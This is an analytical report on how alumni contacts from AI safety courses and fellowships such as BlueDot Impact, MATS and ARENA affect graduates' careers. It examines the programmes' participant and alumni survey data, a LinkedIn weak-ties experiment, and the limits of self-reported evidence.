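# Alumni networks from AI safety courses and fellowships: how they help careers and how well that is measured

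## What the claim says and how contacts from a course could help a career

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people enter the field through short courses and fellowships that nonprofits run in cohorts, groups of people who take a programme together. Participants get to know each other, their teachers and guest speakers, and organisers often help them stay in touch afterwards through Slack groups, events and introductions. These contacts and the arrangements that maintain them make up the programme's alumni network. Many organisers and graduates credit it with jobs, collaborations and funding.

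Three well-known programmes differ considerably in how closely they bring people together. BlueDot Impact began as reading groups in Cambridge in 2021 and has since taught more than 10,000 people, according to its *About us* page. Its courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity are free and online, and each takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. In the format described in BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, participants read and write for two to three hours before each session, then meet about eight peers and an expert facilitator on Zoom for two hours. Applicants to that course should know roughly how language models work, but BlueDot encourages people who fit none of its target profiles to apply.

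MATS is a research fellowship, closer to an apprenticeship than to a class. Each fellow works in Berkeley or London on a project under an established researcher. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists 631 participants since late 2021 and gives the programme's length as 12 weeks, though the autumn 2026 programme lasted 10. MATS takes people from policy, physics and public health as well as machine learning, and does not require earlier work in AI safety. For summer 2026, it received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers.

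ARENA is a four-to-five-week course in machine learning engineering for AI safety. It is taught at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that houses several research organisations and training programmes. ARENA looks for applicants with good Python skills and some mathematics, pays for participants' travel, housing and food, and plans for about 30 participants a run. Its eighth run, in May and June 2026, had 571 applicants, of whom 27 started and 26 finished.

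People who praise the contacts from such programmes may mean any of three things. The first is only that the contacts are valuable, which few would dispute. The second is that they are worth at least as much as the teaching. ARENA reports that participants in its fourth run most often named meeting like-minded peers as their most valuable gain, which comes close to this claim. The third is that the contacts keep helping for years. The first claim can be true of a graduate when the other two are false. She could get a job through one introduction, but have learned far more from the exercises than from her peers, and never speak to the cohort again.

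The claims also need different evidence. Showing that contacts are valuable requires comparing graduates who have them with similar people who do not. Ranking contacts against teaching requires separating their effects, which is hard because the same programme provides both to the same people in the same weeks. Only a follow-up lasting years can show that the benefit lasts.

### What a graduate gets that a reader does not

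ARENA puts its course materials online and BlueDot publishes reading lists, so a diligent person can study much of the content without enrolling. The right way to judge what contacts could add is to compare participants with people who study the material alone.

The most obvious benefit of contacts from a course is news of job openings. BlueDot Impact says job leads appear daily in its community Slack. This advantage is limited because people without such contacts can read public listings such as the 80,000 Hours job board, where ARENA itself advertises. They miss information that is never listed, such as a role that a team is still discussing or what a hiring manager really wants from an applicant. Course participants can learn some of this at talks and lunches. In 2026, ARENA's participants heard careers talks from Matthew Wearden of MATS and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, with time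 for questions.

A referral brings an application to a hiring manager's attention, while a reference tells the manager what the applicant is like to work with. BlueDot's staff look out for promising participants during a course and introduce them to hiring managers and to the people who run fellowships. But a facilitator spends only twelve hours with a whole group, over six two-hour discussions, which is enough to notice someone sharp but not much to base a reference on. A MATS mentor sees a fellow's research develop over 10 or 12 weeks, and some MATS alumni say a mentor's reference helped them. Someone who only reads the course material has nobody to give such a reference, but can partly make up for it by publishing projects and writing, which the employers in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) strongly urged candidates to do. They also advised candidates to attend events and get to know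 people, especially in Washington.

A blog is a poorer substitute for meeting collaborators and co-founders. Hobbhahn, who took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23 and now runs Apollo Research, has written that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." He explains that founders have to know and trust each other, and that at MATS they could follow each other's research and find out whom they liked working with before committing. Jay Bailey, another alumnus, later won funding for a project with a collaborator he had met there. MATS chose both testimonials for its own website, so they show that this can happen but not how often. ARENA also lets participants try working together, on a smaller scale. They program in pairs and rate the experience each day, and an algorithm uses the ratings to match them with the partners they work with best. People who do the exercises alone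 can join ARENA's open Slack group for self-study, but they miss the experience of working closely with a partner.

Sometimes the funder a graduate knows is the programme itself. BlueDot Impact offers Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 for projects and events, and grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people who are changing careers or starting organisations. It has awarded $12.6 million in all. BlueDot accepts applications at any time, presumably from anyone, but its staff may already have seen how a graduate argues and writes. MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and over 80% of them get it.

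Finally, knowing others in the field may help people stay in it. Moving into AI safety can mean leaving a secure job for a string of applications and short grants, and it is easier to persist among people who are doing the same. Someone studying alone can also give up without anyone noticing. In the post that announced the organisation, BlueDot Impact argued that people who study a field together over a sustained period, and explore its careers, are more likely to move into it. It listed better networking "to create high-value connections" among its tasks. Bailey went home to Australia after MATS "fired up to keep working". Still, the argument is a guess about motivation, and people determined enough to finish a demanding programme might have persisted anyway.

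If contacts do help a career for years, the most likely reason is that peers move into more senior roles. Thomas Larsen was a MATS fellow in 2022 and later became a guest fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker. Nina Panickssery was a fellow in 2023, joined Anthropic, and has since mentored in several programme cohorts, including MATS's. A classmate who can't help in the first year may be hiring or making grants by the fourth, and could then help a peer who has stayed in touch.

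### How programmes keep graduates in touch

BlueDot Impact's alumni activities are the most publicly visible. It maintains an opt-in alumni directory and a curated Slack workspace, and holds regular question-and-answer and networking events. Its calendar has listed a picnic in San Francisco and a holiday social in London, the latter with LISA. For people who have already decided to work on AI safety, it runs in-person programmes, which it describes as a source of "context and connections". It has also opened a Zoom room that never closes. *Launching the Technical AI Safety Club* says that alumni and current participants can drop in at any hour and usually find somebody there. That was a hope at launch, and BlueDot has not published attendance figures, how many graduates still read the Slack after a year, or how many jobs began with a message there.

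ARENA builds contacts mainly by introducing new participants to past ones. Since its fifth run, it has offered each cohort one-to-one conversations with ARENA alumni who now work in AI safety. New participants can ask how someone with a similar background found a first job, and the conversations give alumni a reason to stay in contact with the programme. Alumni also teach and give talks, sometimes at programmes other than their own. Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, gave one of ARENA's careers talks, and Panickssery returned to MATS as a mentor.

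MATS and ARENA may well have alumni Slack groups and reunions too, but no public source documents their use. The Slack group that ARENA advertises is for anyone who studies its material independently. Outsiders can therefore see contacts forming during these two programmes' weeks on site, but very little of what happens to those contacts later.

### Weak ties and the LinkedIn experiment

Most people whom a graduate meets on a course will remain acquaintances. Sociologists call these relationships weak ties, in contrast to the strong ties between close friends, and have argued since the 1970s that weak ties are the better source of jobs. MIT News explains that an acquaintance's circle overlaps less with one's own, and so contains information that one's friends do not have. Testing this is difficult because ambitious and sociable people make more contacts and also find more jobs. Wang and Uzzi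 (2022) point out in a *Science* commentary that although many studies had invoked the idea, none had tested it causally.

The test came from a team at LinkedIn, MIT, Harvard and Stanford. LinkedIn suggests new connections through a feature called "People You May Know", and it had randomly given members different versions of the algorithm behind it. Some versions led members to form more weak ties than others did. The team analysed two waves of these experiments. The first, in 2015, covered over 4 million members, who made 19 million new connections. The second, in 2019, covered more than 16 million, who made about 2 billion connections, sent more than 70 million job applications and started 600,000 new jobs.

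The researchers counted a "job transmission" when one member joined a company at least a year after a contact had reported working there, and the two had been connected for at least a year. They measured the strength of a tie by how often the two people exchanged messages and, separately, by how much their contacts overlapped. Overlap is the number of contacts they shared divided by the number of different people either of them knew, leaving out the pair themselves. Two members with 200 contacts each and 5 in common have an overlap of 5/393, or about 0.01. With 100 in common, their overlap is 100/298, or about 0.34.

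In the raw data, strong ties were associated with more job moves. The pattern reversed when the researchers used only the differences in people's networks that the random assignment had caused. When they measured tie strength by messages, the weakest ties raised the chance of a job move most. When they measured it by shared contacts, the chance rose up to about ten contacts in common and then fell. The effect of any single new tie was small, well under 1%. Weak ties also led to more job applications than strong ones in industries that rely heavily on software or are suited to artificial intelligence, but this comparison covered only applications, not jobs.

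The finding about digital industries may not apply directly to AI safety. BlueDot estimates that only a few thousand people work to make AI go well. Two researchers who have spent a year around the same London office could easily share far more than ten contacts, and then neither has much news that the other lacks. A newcomer, by contrast, shares no contacts with a researcher at Apollo. Going by the LinkedIn curve, a few shared contacts would help her, and a facilitator and some classmates might supply them. But her classmates may be poor sources of news, as most of them are also new to the field. If the weak-tie argument holds here, the valuable acquaintances are the staff, the guests and the older alumni.

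After 23 interviews in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders, MATS concluded that AI safety organisations hire very selectively because they have too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones. An employer with room for one beginner will want to hear from someone who has seen the applicant work, and someone who only met the applicant on a Zoom call can't provide that. Strong ties may therefore matter more in AI safety than they did in the LinkedIn experiment, which did not observe whether contacts passed on tips or recommendations. Where jobs are few, a contact may determine who gets one without increasing the number of people working in the field.

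### People without contacts

If referrals decide who gets hired, people without contacts lose out, and employers miss potential hires. BlueDot Impact itself raises this objection in *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the announcement of an online panel about operations and management jobs. It says that "Referrals and ecosystem fluency do most of the work", which leaves outsiders without a clear route in. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers* similarly argues that matching through ad hoc referrals and personal networks does not scale and regularly misses promising candidates. Both are mainly about generalists, the people who run programmes and organisations. Generalists have had little equivalent to the fellowships that aspiring researchers can cite as a track record.

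The reply is that open courses give outsiders a way to acquire the contacts they lack, and it has some merit. BlueDot charges nothing and forms groups across time zones, so participants don't have to live near London or San Francisco. BlueDot Impact's *Community Onboarding and Networking session* offered one-to-one speed networking to anyone who had finished a free course that takes less than two hours. BlueDot Impact's *Canada Virtual AI Safety Meet-Up!* was open to people who were simply curious, and advertised the chance to talk with alumni and researchers.

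Open events mostly produce acquaintances. The relationships that could support a reference or a joint project come from weeks of shared work, and the programmes that offer this turn away nearly everyone who applies. MATS made offers to about one in eighteen applicants, and about one in twenty ARENA applicants started the programme. ARENA also advertises through fairly narrow channels, because it wants applicants who already know something about AI safety, and 8 of the 26 people who finished its eighth run had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships. So some of the best new contacts go to people who already had contacts. The open route is limited too, because an introduction that thousands of applicants can get will not set many of them apart, and by BlueDot's own figures its graduates already outnumber the few thousand people in the field.

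## What ARENA participants name on their last day

ARENA comes close to testing the second claim directly. In a questionnaire on the last day of each run, it asks participants, "What was the most valuable thing you gained from the programme?" They answer in their own words. ARENA has published the results for five runs, from 4.0 (autumn 2024) to 8.0 (mid-2026).

Participants are still in the building when ARENA asks, so nearly all of them respond, including some who might ignore an email a year later. Everyone answered the question in ARENA 7.0 and 8.0, all but one in 6.0, and 23 of 28 in 5.0.

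### How the staff count the answers

ARENA's staff highlight key words in the answers, look for recurring themes, and count how many participants mention each one. Each participant counts only once under a theme but can count under several. One 4.0 participant, for example, named both a network of researchers and the experience of building a language model. In 8.0, ARENA counted 39 mentions from 26 people. ARENA asks for the single most valuable thing, but its count gives the same weight to a gain added as an afterthought and one that mattered far more than any other.

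Sorting the answers takes judgement. In ARENA 5.0, one participant named the skills passed on in pair programming and said a deeper understanding of the AI safety community also seemed very helpful. ARENA gives this answer as an example of gaining skills and of learning to study independently, but not of meeting people. That is reasonable, though someone else might have counted it under all three. ARENA doesn't mention having a second person sort the answers independently, and it publishes only some of them.

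The themes have also changed. In 4.0 and 5.0, the staff counted "meeting talented and like-minded people". Since 6.0 they have counted "making personal connections in the AI safety field", which more easily includes meeting a researcher at lunch. In 5.0 they also had separate themes for the ability to learn independently (7 people) and to carry out a project quickly (4 people). They have since dropped both, and presumably now count such answers under skills or confidence.

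The staff have little reason to favour contacts over skills, since ARENA's stated mission is to provide both. But the answers don't seem to be anonymous. ARENA mentions that the youngest and oldest participants in 6.0, aged 18 and 53, both rated their enjoyment highly, so the staff could link at least some answers to individuals. Participants who may soon want a reference from the staff have a reason to be generous. That probably inflates praise for everything more than it changes how the themes rank.

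### Contacts against skills

The table shows how many people named each of the three main themes, with percentages of those who answered.

| Run | Dates | People who answered | Contacts | Skills | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 | Sept–Oct 2024 | Not stated (33 took part) | Named most often | Count only in a chart | Third most often |
| ARENA 5.0 | Apr–May 2025 | 23 | 9 (39%) | 13 (57%) | 6 (26%) |
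| ARENA 6.0 | Sept–Oct 2025 | 26 | 14 (54%) | 11 (42%) | 13 (50%) |
| ARENA 7.0 | Jan–Feb 2026 | 29 | 12 (41%) | 14 (48%) | 12 (41%) |
| ARENA 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 26 | 12 (46%) | 18 (69%) | 5 (19%) |
| 5.0 to 8.0 together | | 104 | 47 (45%) | 56 (54%) | 36 (35%) |

Most of these percentages differ from the ones ARENA published because this report divides every count by the number of respondents, to make the runs comparable. ARENA did the same for 5.0, so 9 out of 23 people naming contacts became 39%. From 6.0 onwards, it divided by the total number of mentions, so 14 out of 46 became 30%. The share of respondents naming contacts rose from 39% to 54% between the two runs, although the published figure fell.

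ARENA also states that 96% of the answers in 5.0 named either technical skills or relationships. This figure appears to come from adding the two counts and dividing the total, 22, by 23. That is correct only if nobody named both, but one participant described the most valuable gain as experience of machine learning coding together with connections to the other participants.

Contacts came first in two of the five runs and skills in the other three. Over the four runs with published counts, somewhat more people named skills. Almost half of participants named contacts without prompting, which shows that contacts are a major part of what they value, but these results don't support the claim that contacts matter more than teaching.

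A few answers decide which theme leads in a single run. Moving two answers from the leading theme to the other would have reversed the order in either 6.0 or 7.0. It would have taken three in 5.0, four in 8.0, and only five in all four runs combined. In 5.0, five participants didn't answer, which is more than the gap of four between skills and contacts. The rise of skills from 42% in 6.0 to 69% in 8.0 isn't good evidence of a trend, especially as the 8.0 cohort had more doctoral students from outside AI safety and rated its initial knowledge lower than the 7.0 cohort had.

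The ranking also depends on whether confidence is counted with skills. ARENA says it separated the two because many people in 4.0 mentioned confidence specifically. Several of them meant confidence in writing code or implementing ideas from papers, which sounds like a result of the teaching. If confidence is counted with skills, contacts no longer lead even in 6.0, where skills and confidence together received 24 mentions and contacts received 14, although some people probably mentioned both skills and confidence.

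But confidence can come from other people too. In a discussion of *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, which recommends replacing most of the exercises with week-long research projects, one past participant said the most valuable things ARENA had provided were the confidence to pursue research, the validation of being accepted, relationships with other participants, and exposure to the people at LISA. This person, who had since completed MATS, thought the exercises had done little to improve their research. This is one opinion, from someone arguing that the teaching should change, but the commenter had done research since the course and could judge what had proved useful, which nobody can do on the last day.

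Participants may also interpret the question differently. One member of the 5.0 cohort reasoned that the connections and discussions must be the most valuable part, because the course material was available online and could be studied alone, though with much more effort. Someone who had the same experience but thought about what they can do now that they couldn't do five weeks ago would name skills. The first participant is judging what the programme added beyond self-study, which is closer to what an organiser needs to know, but ARENA's question doesn't require that comparison.

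### The value of being at LISA

ARENA also asks participants to rate, out of 10, how valuable it was to be based at LISA. The averages for ARENA 4.0 to 8.0 were 8.9, 9.6, 9.7, 9.9 and 9.4. Each is higher than the same cohort's rating of the teaching, which ranged from 8.3 to 9.3. These scores don't show that the people around them helped participants more than the lessons did, because rating how useful an office was is different from rating how good the teaching was. In the four runs from 5.0 onwards, participants also rated ARENA's logistics above its teaching, but that doesn't mean well-organised travel and meals were worth more than the course. The LISA scores also have almost no room to rise. In 7.0, ARENA received 26 scores of 10 and three of 9.

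The rating also reflects the conditions participants worked in. They praised the speakers and the lunchtime conversations, but also the free food, the quiet room and the absence of distractions. The score fell to 9.4 in ARENA 8.0, when four participants complained that crowding made it hard to concentrate. Crowding could have lowered the score even if they had met just as many useful people as earlier cohorts.

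Participants also meet people at LISA from outside their cohort. ARENA lists Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact among the organisations there, and during 4.0 the office held about 80 to 100 people. One 4.0 participant was pleased to have met people from Apollo and BlueDot, and another had compared notes with a team from the research programme LASR Labs that was working on a similar problem. A 6.0 participant named connections with members of other programmes as the most valuable part of the course.

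These contacts may be better sources of job news than fellow beginners, but they are not part of an ARENA alumni network. The count of "personal connections" therefore includes both friendships within the cohort, which an alumni Slack group could keep up, and acquaintances in the building, which depend on where ARENA rents desks. An online course with equally good participants might produce the first and almost none of the second. All five runs took place at LISA, so there is no ARENA cohort from another location to compare them with.

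In 7.0, ARENA housed everyone in one building near the office for the first time, and participants praised the chance to get to know each other outside the course. In 8.0, participants had a 40-minute journey to work, and several thought that living closer would have brought the group together more. Yet 12 people named contacts in each run, out of 29 in 7.0 and 26 in 8.0. The numbers are too small to show that housing makes no difference, but there is no sign that more people name contacts when a cohort is closer-knit.

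### Jobs by the last day

At the end of ARENA 8.0, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety that would start within four months. All six had received their offers before the course began, so the people they met there can't have helped them get those jobs. Another six were in hiring processes, and two of them told ARENA that this was a direct result of being based at ARENA and LISA.

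ARENA describes the two as "counterfactual placements", meaning they would not have happened without the programme. But neither person had yet been placed anywhere, and the evidence is self-attribution, a participant's own judgement of what caused an outcome. They may well be right, but someone invited to apply over lunch knows where the invitation came from without knowing whether the same employer would have noticed their application a month later.

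Not all the job offers in the earlier runs can be credited to ARENA either. Eight people in 5.0 had confirmed positions, but most already had their offers when they arrived, and ARENA says they came largely to prepare for those roles. In 6.0, four people had full-time offers, some of them to continue work they were already doing. One more had found a part-time role through the programme, and at least two were in hiring processes that had started because of it. In 7.0, four were in hiring processes, and one of them credited ARENA.

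Four participants in 4.0 also had full-time positions by the end. ARENA presents these jobs as a sign that the programme was achieving its goals, but doesn't explain how the participants got them. A commenter asked whether the four had joined organisations based at LISA or benefited from other networking effects, and what would have happened otherwise. These questions matter because a job offer at the end of a course could come from a contact, a new skill, or an application sent months earlier.

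Over the last three runs, 82 participants credited ARENA with one part-time role and at least five hiring processes. Some of these may have come more from the training than from an introduction. The small total doesn't show that contacts are useless, because hiring often takes months and most participants were still applying or planning to apply when they filled in the survey.

### Weeks saved and contacts kept

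ARENA tries to measure what its teaching adds by asking participants how long they would have needed to learn each part of the course to the same standard alone. In ARENA 8.0, the average estimates were 2.6 weeks for the fundamentals of neural networks, 2.4 for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), 3.3 for reinforcement learning, and 1.3 for testing language models. These add up to 9.6 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching. The totals for the other runs ranged from 9.3 to 10.8 weeks.

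Participants guessed that the course had saved them between five and seven weeks compared with studying alone. They had just finished a course they enjoyed, but their guesses are still useful, partly because they differ between parts of the course. Participants thought they could have learned the material on testing models almost as quickly by themselves, so ARENA can see where its teaching adds least.

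A participant can estimate the benefit of ARENA's teaching at about six weeks, but ARENA has no similar measure for contacts. Although 12 out of 26 people mentioned the benefit of contacts, ARENA doesn't report how many people a typical participant got to know, how many of them the participant could ask for advice or a reference, or how many they would soon have met anyway at a conference or on another fellowship.

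The self-study estimates also include some of the benefit of studying with others. One participant in ARENA 8.0 wrote that the program's main benefit was not speed but "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another doubted that they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone. For people like these, the estimate of 9.6 weeks is too low, because they would have given up. Classmates therefore made possible some of what the survey records as skills, even if they don't stay in touch afterwards.

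On the last day, participants know whether they can build a small language model, but they can only predict whether any of their new contacts will matter. One participant in ARENA 4.0 expected the final project and the connections "to be the most valuable in the future". That cohort finished in October 2024, and ARENA's reports on the next four runs, the last of which ended in June 2026, include no follow-up survey of it. In the discussion of *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, an organiser of ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA, acknowledged that surveys at the end of a programme can mislead and said that ARBOx was following up with its own participants after six months.

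ARENA's reports contain one example of a tie that lasted more than a year, between Liza Tennant and the organisers. Tennant took part in ARENA 5.0 and gave a talk to her own cohort. She returned to speak at each of the next three runs, by then as a researcher at Google DeepMind. ARENA has not reported whether she and her classmates are still in touch, or whether any of them has found work through another.

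## What MATS alumni credit months or years later

A year after a programme, graduates know whether someone they met there became a co-author or recommended them to an employer. In 2024 and again in 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni about their careers. Many credited the people they had met, but skills ranked first both times when MATS asked how the programme had helped.

### Peers and mentors

In early to mid-2024, MATS received responses from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. This was 46% of the alumni of those programmes. AI safety was a much smaller field then, with about 500 technical researchers by MATS's estimate, so a cohort of 60 fellows was a sizeable addition.

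Of the respondents, 82% told MATS that their peers were either the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Through MATS, 63% had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the types of connection MATS listed.

These ratings don't show that peers mattered more than mentors to a typical fellow. Someone who got most of the value from a mentor and a fair amount from peers would count towards both figures. Mentorship could also score lower if it was very useful to some fellows and poor for others, while peers were fairly useful to everyone. MATS found that alumni got less from mentors who had little time or experience. In the winter 2023–24 programme, the median fellow communicated with their mentor for two hours a week, whereas the other fellows were around all day. One fellow with a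 distant mentor told MATS that another fellow, a staff member and conversations with peers had made up for it.

Fellows gave mentors more of the credit when surveyed at the end of the programme. In winter 2023–24, 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS, and half of the others chose their peers. The summer before, 61% said that at least half the value came from their mentor. Perhaps a mentor's help is most obvious during the programme, and the value of peers becomes clear later. But the questions and most of the respondents were different, so the change may have nothing to do with time.

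Peers also seem to matter more to newcomers. In summer 2023, fellows who would otherwise have spent the summer at an AI safety organisation credited more of the programme's value to their mentor, even after MATS controlled for their ratings of that mentor. MATS took this as a sign that people who already had connections gained less from the other fellows and from Berkeley's research community. This is a correlation in one cohort of 60, but it makes sense that a new contact helps someone with few contacts more than someone with many.

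### What helped in hiring

Just over half of the 2024 respondents (39 people) had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. When MATS asked how the programme had helped in these hiring rounds, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them credentials that employers recognise, and 8% said it hadn't contributed. MATS doesn't say how many people these percentages are based on. If they are based on those 39, 19 people named skills and 15 named credentials.

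MATS singled out skills and credentials here rather than contacts, even though peers had the highest rating overall. One likely reason is that most peers were beginners, so few could hire anyone, and some were presumably applying for the same jobs.

Peers also help in ways that have little to do with getting a job. In 2024, 29% of respondents were doing alignment research independently, without the colleagues an employer would provide. One respondent told MATS that researchers met through the programme now asked for comments on drafts and discussed future work, which helped the respondent keep up with the field. Another joined the LISA office through MATS and made friends at several organisations, who passed on information. A third described getting to know the field as "an osmosis process" that was hard to credit to anyone in particular.

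Contacts may also have helped people get jobs in ways that the survey recorded under skills or credentials. If a peer teaches a fellow to run experiments and they write a paper together, the fellow will probably say that her skills and the paper got her hired. One alumnus credited a job to "the skills I built and workshop paper I produced at MATS", without mentioning whether anyone had helped with either.

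The career obstacles fellows reported also suggest this. Over the winter 2023–24 programme, a lack of mentors and a lack of collaborators were among the obstacles that shrank most. At the end, over 60% of fellows still told MATS that their publication record was an obstacle, a larger share than cited a lack of mentors or collaborators.

However, 46% of respondents to the 2024 survey said that more connections to collaborators would be valuable, and 39% wanted job recommendations. If all 72 respondents answered both questions about collaborators, at least six had already met a collaborator through MATS and wanted more. Their earlier collaborators may still have been useful, since a new project can require another person. MATS concluded that it could do more to introduce people and help them find jobs, although it had held a career fair at each of its previous four programmes.

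In a smaller follow-up, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36 fellows who had taken part in a four-month extension, about five months after it ended in July 2024. Many found the MATS Slack workspace helpful for job leads and possible collaborations, and one said of a new job that it "probably only happened because of MATS". But three of the 18 were unemployed, and job leads are of limited use when there are few vacancies. MATS also found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI models) and had done so.

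Fellows sometimes missed useful introductions. One group set out to extend a former fellow's research without knowing that person, and MATS thinks an early conversation could have saved them several weeks. MATS considered such introductions practical when the same staff member had managed both projects, but difficult to arrange across whole cohorts.

### The alumni who didn't answer

If the 72 people who answered the 2024 survey were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all, and about 85 didn't answer. Of the 72, 45 had met a research collaborator. The share among all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 29% (45 of 157), if none of the other 85 had met one, to 83% (130 of 157), if all of them had. The table applies the same calculation to the other results.

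| Answer in the 2024 survey | Respondents (of 72) | Share of respondents | Possible share of all alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers were the most valuable part or a significant portion | 59 | 82% | 38–92% |
| Mentorship was the most valuable part or a significant portion | 52 | 72% | 33–87% |
| Met a research collaborator | 45 | 63% | 29–83% |
| Met a mentor or adviser | 39 | 54% | 25–79% |
| Made none of the listed connections | 11 | 15% | 7–61% |

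The ranges for peers and mentorship overlap so much that answers from the 85 alumni who didn't respond could easily reverse the order of the two. A majority of all alumni met a collaborator only if at least 34 of those 85 did. If the 85 met collaborators at half the rate of respondents, the overall share would be about 46%.

The lowest figures are unlikely, because surveys with much higher response rates also found that fellows made contacts. At the start and end of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows how many professionals they could approach for career advice and how many people they could ask to work on a project. The median increase was five on both questions. Fellows who took part remotely reported smaller increases, which suggests that meeting in person helped, although only five of the 63 were remote throughout.

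These counts are rough. Fellows couldn't see their earlier answers, and one fellow in summer 2023 reported 30 professional contacts at first and 20 later, which MATS attributed to inconsistent estimates. More importantly, someone a fellow feels able to ask may never become a collaborator. Neither alumni survey gives a comparable count from a year or more later, which would show how many of these relationships lasted.

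Satisfied alumni are more likely to answer the survey because they have a job or a paper to report and may feel they owe the programme a favour. Someone who has left AI safety may assume the survey is meant for others, and someone who is out of work may not want to explain that to the staff. The bias is probably worse for questions about contacts than about skills, because the people who still read the alumni Slack and know the staff are easier to reach, and their contacts have lasted.

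Employment can be checked without relying on survey responses. MATS told a reader that the survey's information on employers was incomplete, and that it was separately researching where each alumnus worked, since this was usually public. It now reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field, close to the 78% of survey respondents who were doing alignment research in 2024. The cohorts differ, but the similar figures give some reason to think that respondents' careers weren't very unusual. No similar check exists for contacts, because introductions and friendships are rarely recorded publicly.

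Even if all alumni responded, MATS would still be relying on them to judge what the programme caused, as with the hiring processes that ARENA's participants credited to the course. In the 2024 survey, 78% told MATS that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a very weak claim, and MATS doesn't report how many chose each answer.

### The 2025 survey

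A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 responses. MATS does not appear to have published it. The results come from MATS (2026), an analysis of how the programme selects fellows, dated 10 May 2026 and intended to help plan that autumn's selection. The analysis has no named author and is not on MATS's website, but it uses application records and mentors' evaluations, so whoever produced it evidently had access to MATS's internal data. Its notes mention an item "saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI tool did some of the work. It is best read as an internal working document that MATS has not necessarily checked or endorsed.

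In this survey, 32 alumni said MATS had increased their research or technical skill, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé, 24 that it had given them professional connections, and 21 that they had benefited from a mentor's reference. Thirteen named one-to-one support from staff. Skills came first and connections third, which contradicts MATS's conclusion that connections and stronger résumés "dominate the list" and that alumni named skills less often. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, an overview of the same analysis, repeats that conclusion.

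Connections (24 mentions) and résumés (30) together have more mentions than skills (32), but this is weak support for the conclusion. Some people may have named both, and almost any two answers combined would exceed skills. Even mentors' references and staff support, fourth and fifth on the list, have 34 mentions between them.

Connections and mentors' references would be better counted together, because both depend on knowing someone. Between 24 and 45 people named at least one, depending on how many named both. Contacts counted this way may therefore have helped more people than skills did, or fewer. A mentor's reference is hard to classify, though, because the mentor also did much of the teaching.

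It is also unclear how many of the 123 respondents answered this question. The answers, including six marked "other", add up to 126, so either most respondents named only one benefit or many named none.

The survey also provides little evidence about the long run. Of the 106 respondents sorted by their latest programme, 33 had last taken part in the summer 2025 programme or its extension, so they had only just finished MATS when they answered, or were still in it. At most 17 of the 123 respondents had last taken part before summer 2023. MATS warns that the survey was voluntary and drew mostly engaged and successful alumni, and suggests treating the results as an upper limit on the programme's impact. That is reasonable for employment or publication rates, but it doesn't help with the ranking of skills and contacts, because nobody knows what the missing alumni would have named.

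### Founders, and people who stayed or drifted away

Founders may be better placed than hired alumni to judge what their contacts did for them, because an organisation often depends on a few particular people having met, while an employer can usually find another candidate. One respondent to the 2024 survey told MATS that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, makes almost the same claim in his testimonial, which MATS also used when it invited applications for summer 2026. The anonymous respondent may well have been Hobbhahn, so the two statements shouldn't be counted as independent evidence.

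Apollo's case is good evidence that a fellowship can bring founders together. Hobbhahn explains that the founders got to know and trust each other at MATS, which he saw for himself. But he can't know whether he would have found other co-founders elsewhere, or whether they would have started a different organisation of equal value.

Other founders made more modest claims. One from Timaeus, a research organisation, thought that something like its research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year. PRISM Eval's founder told MATS that the programme had sped up the organisation's creation by over six months and that it "possibly" would not have happened otherwise. A founder of Cadenza Labs said that Cadenza probably would not have been created without MATS. In these answers, the founders did not separate the effect of the people they met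 from that of the funding, mentorship and free time that MATS also gave them.

The survey also has some of the most direct testimony that contacts keep people in the field. One alumnus wrote that without the community, "I likely wouldn't be as committed to building a career" in AI safety, and called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another expected that being part of the community would make them work harder and plan major life decisions around AI safety. Both described how they felt about their work, but neither said they would have quit without the community.

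The same community had the opposite effect on at least one fellow, who told MATS that the programme had been slightly negative overall, "making me feel like I didn't have my place" in AI safety, and had slowed their involvement. They didn't blame only MATS, and wondered whether the realisation was for the better. A year after the programme, another alumnus called it extraordinarily positive in every respect except socially. People who leave the field because they found they didn't fit in are probably among the least likely to answer an alumni survey.

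## Career records and what would have happened anyway

A programme can use LinkedIn to find out where many of its graduates work, even if they ignore its alumni survey. BlueDot did this for its 2022 course on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The course received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. BlueDot judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. About two years later, it looked all 342 up online, also sent out a survey, and counted 123 working on AI safety more or less full-time.

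The share working in the field had risen from 5% to 36% (BlueDot gives 37%), an increase of 105 people. Twenty of the 105 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already hoped to work in AI safety, and BlueDot credits the course with getting them there sooner and making them more effective.

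At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000. That is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105, or £7,500 for each of the 20 whom BlueDot thinks it redirected. The second figure is a better measure of how much the field grew, but it is probably too low, because BlueDot judged that "most" of the 20 would otherwise be doing something else, then counted all of them in its conclusion. If "most" meant 11, the cost would be about £13,700 each. However, counting only the people who were redirected leaves out the value of speeding up the other 85.

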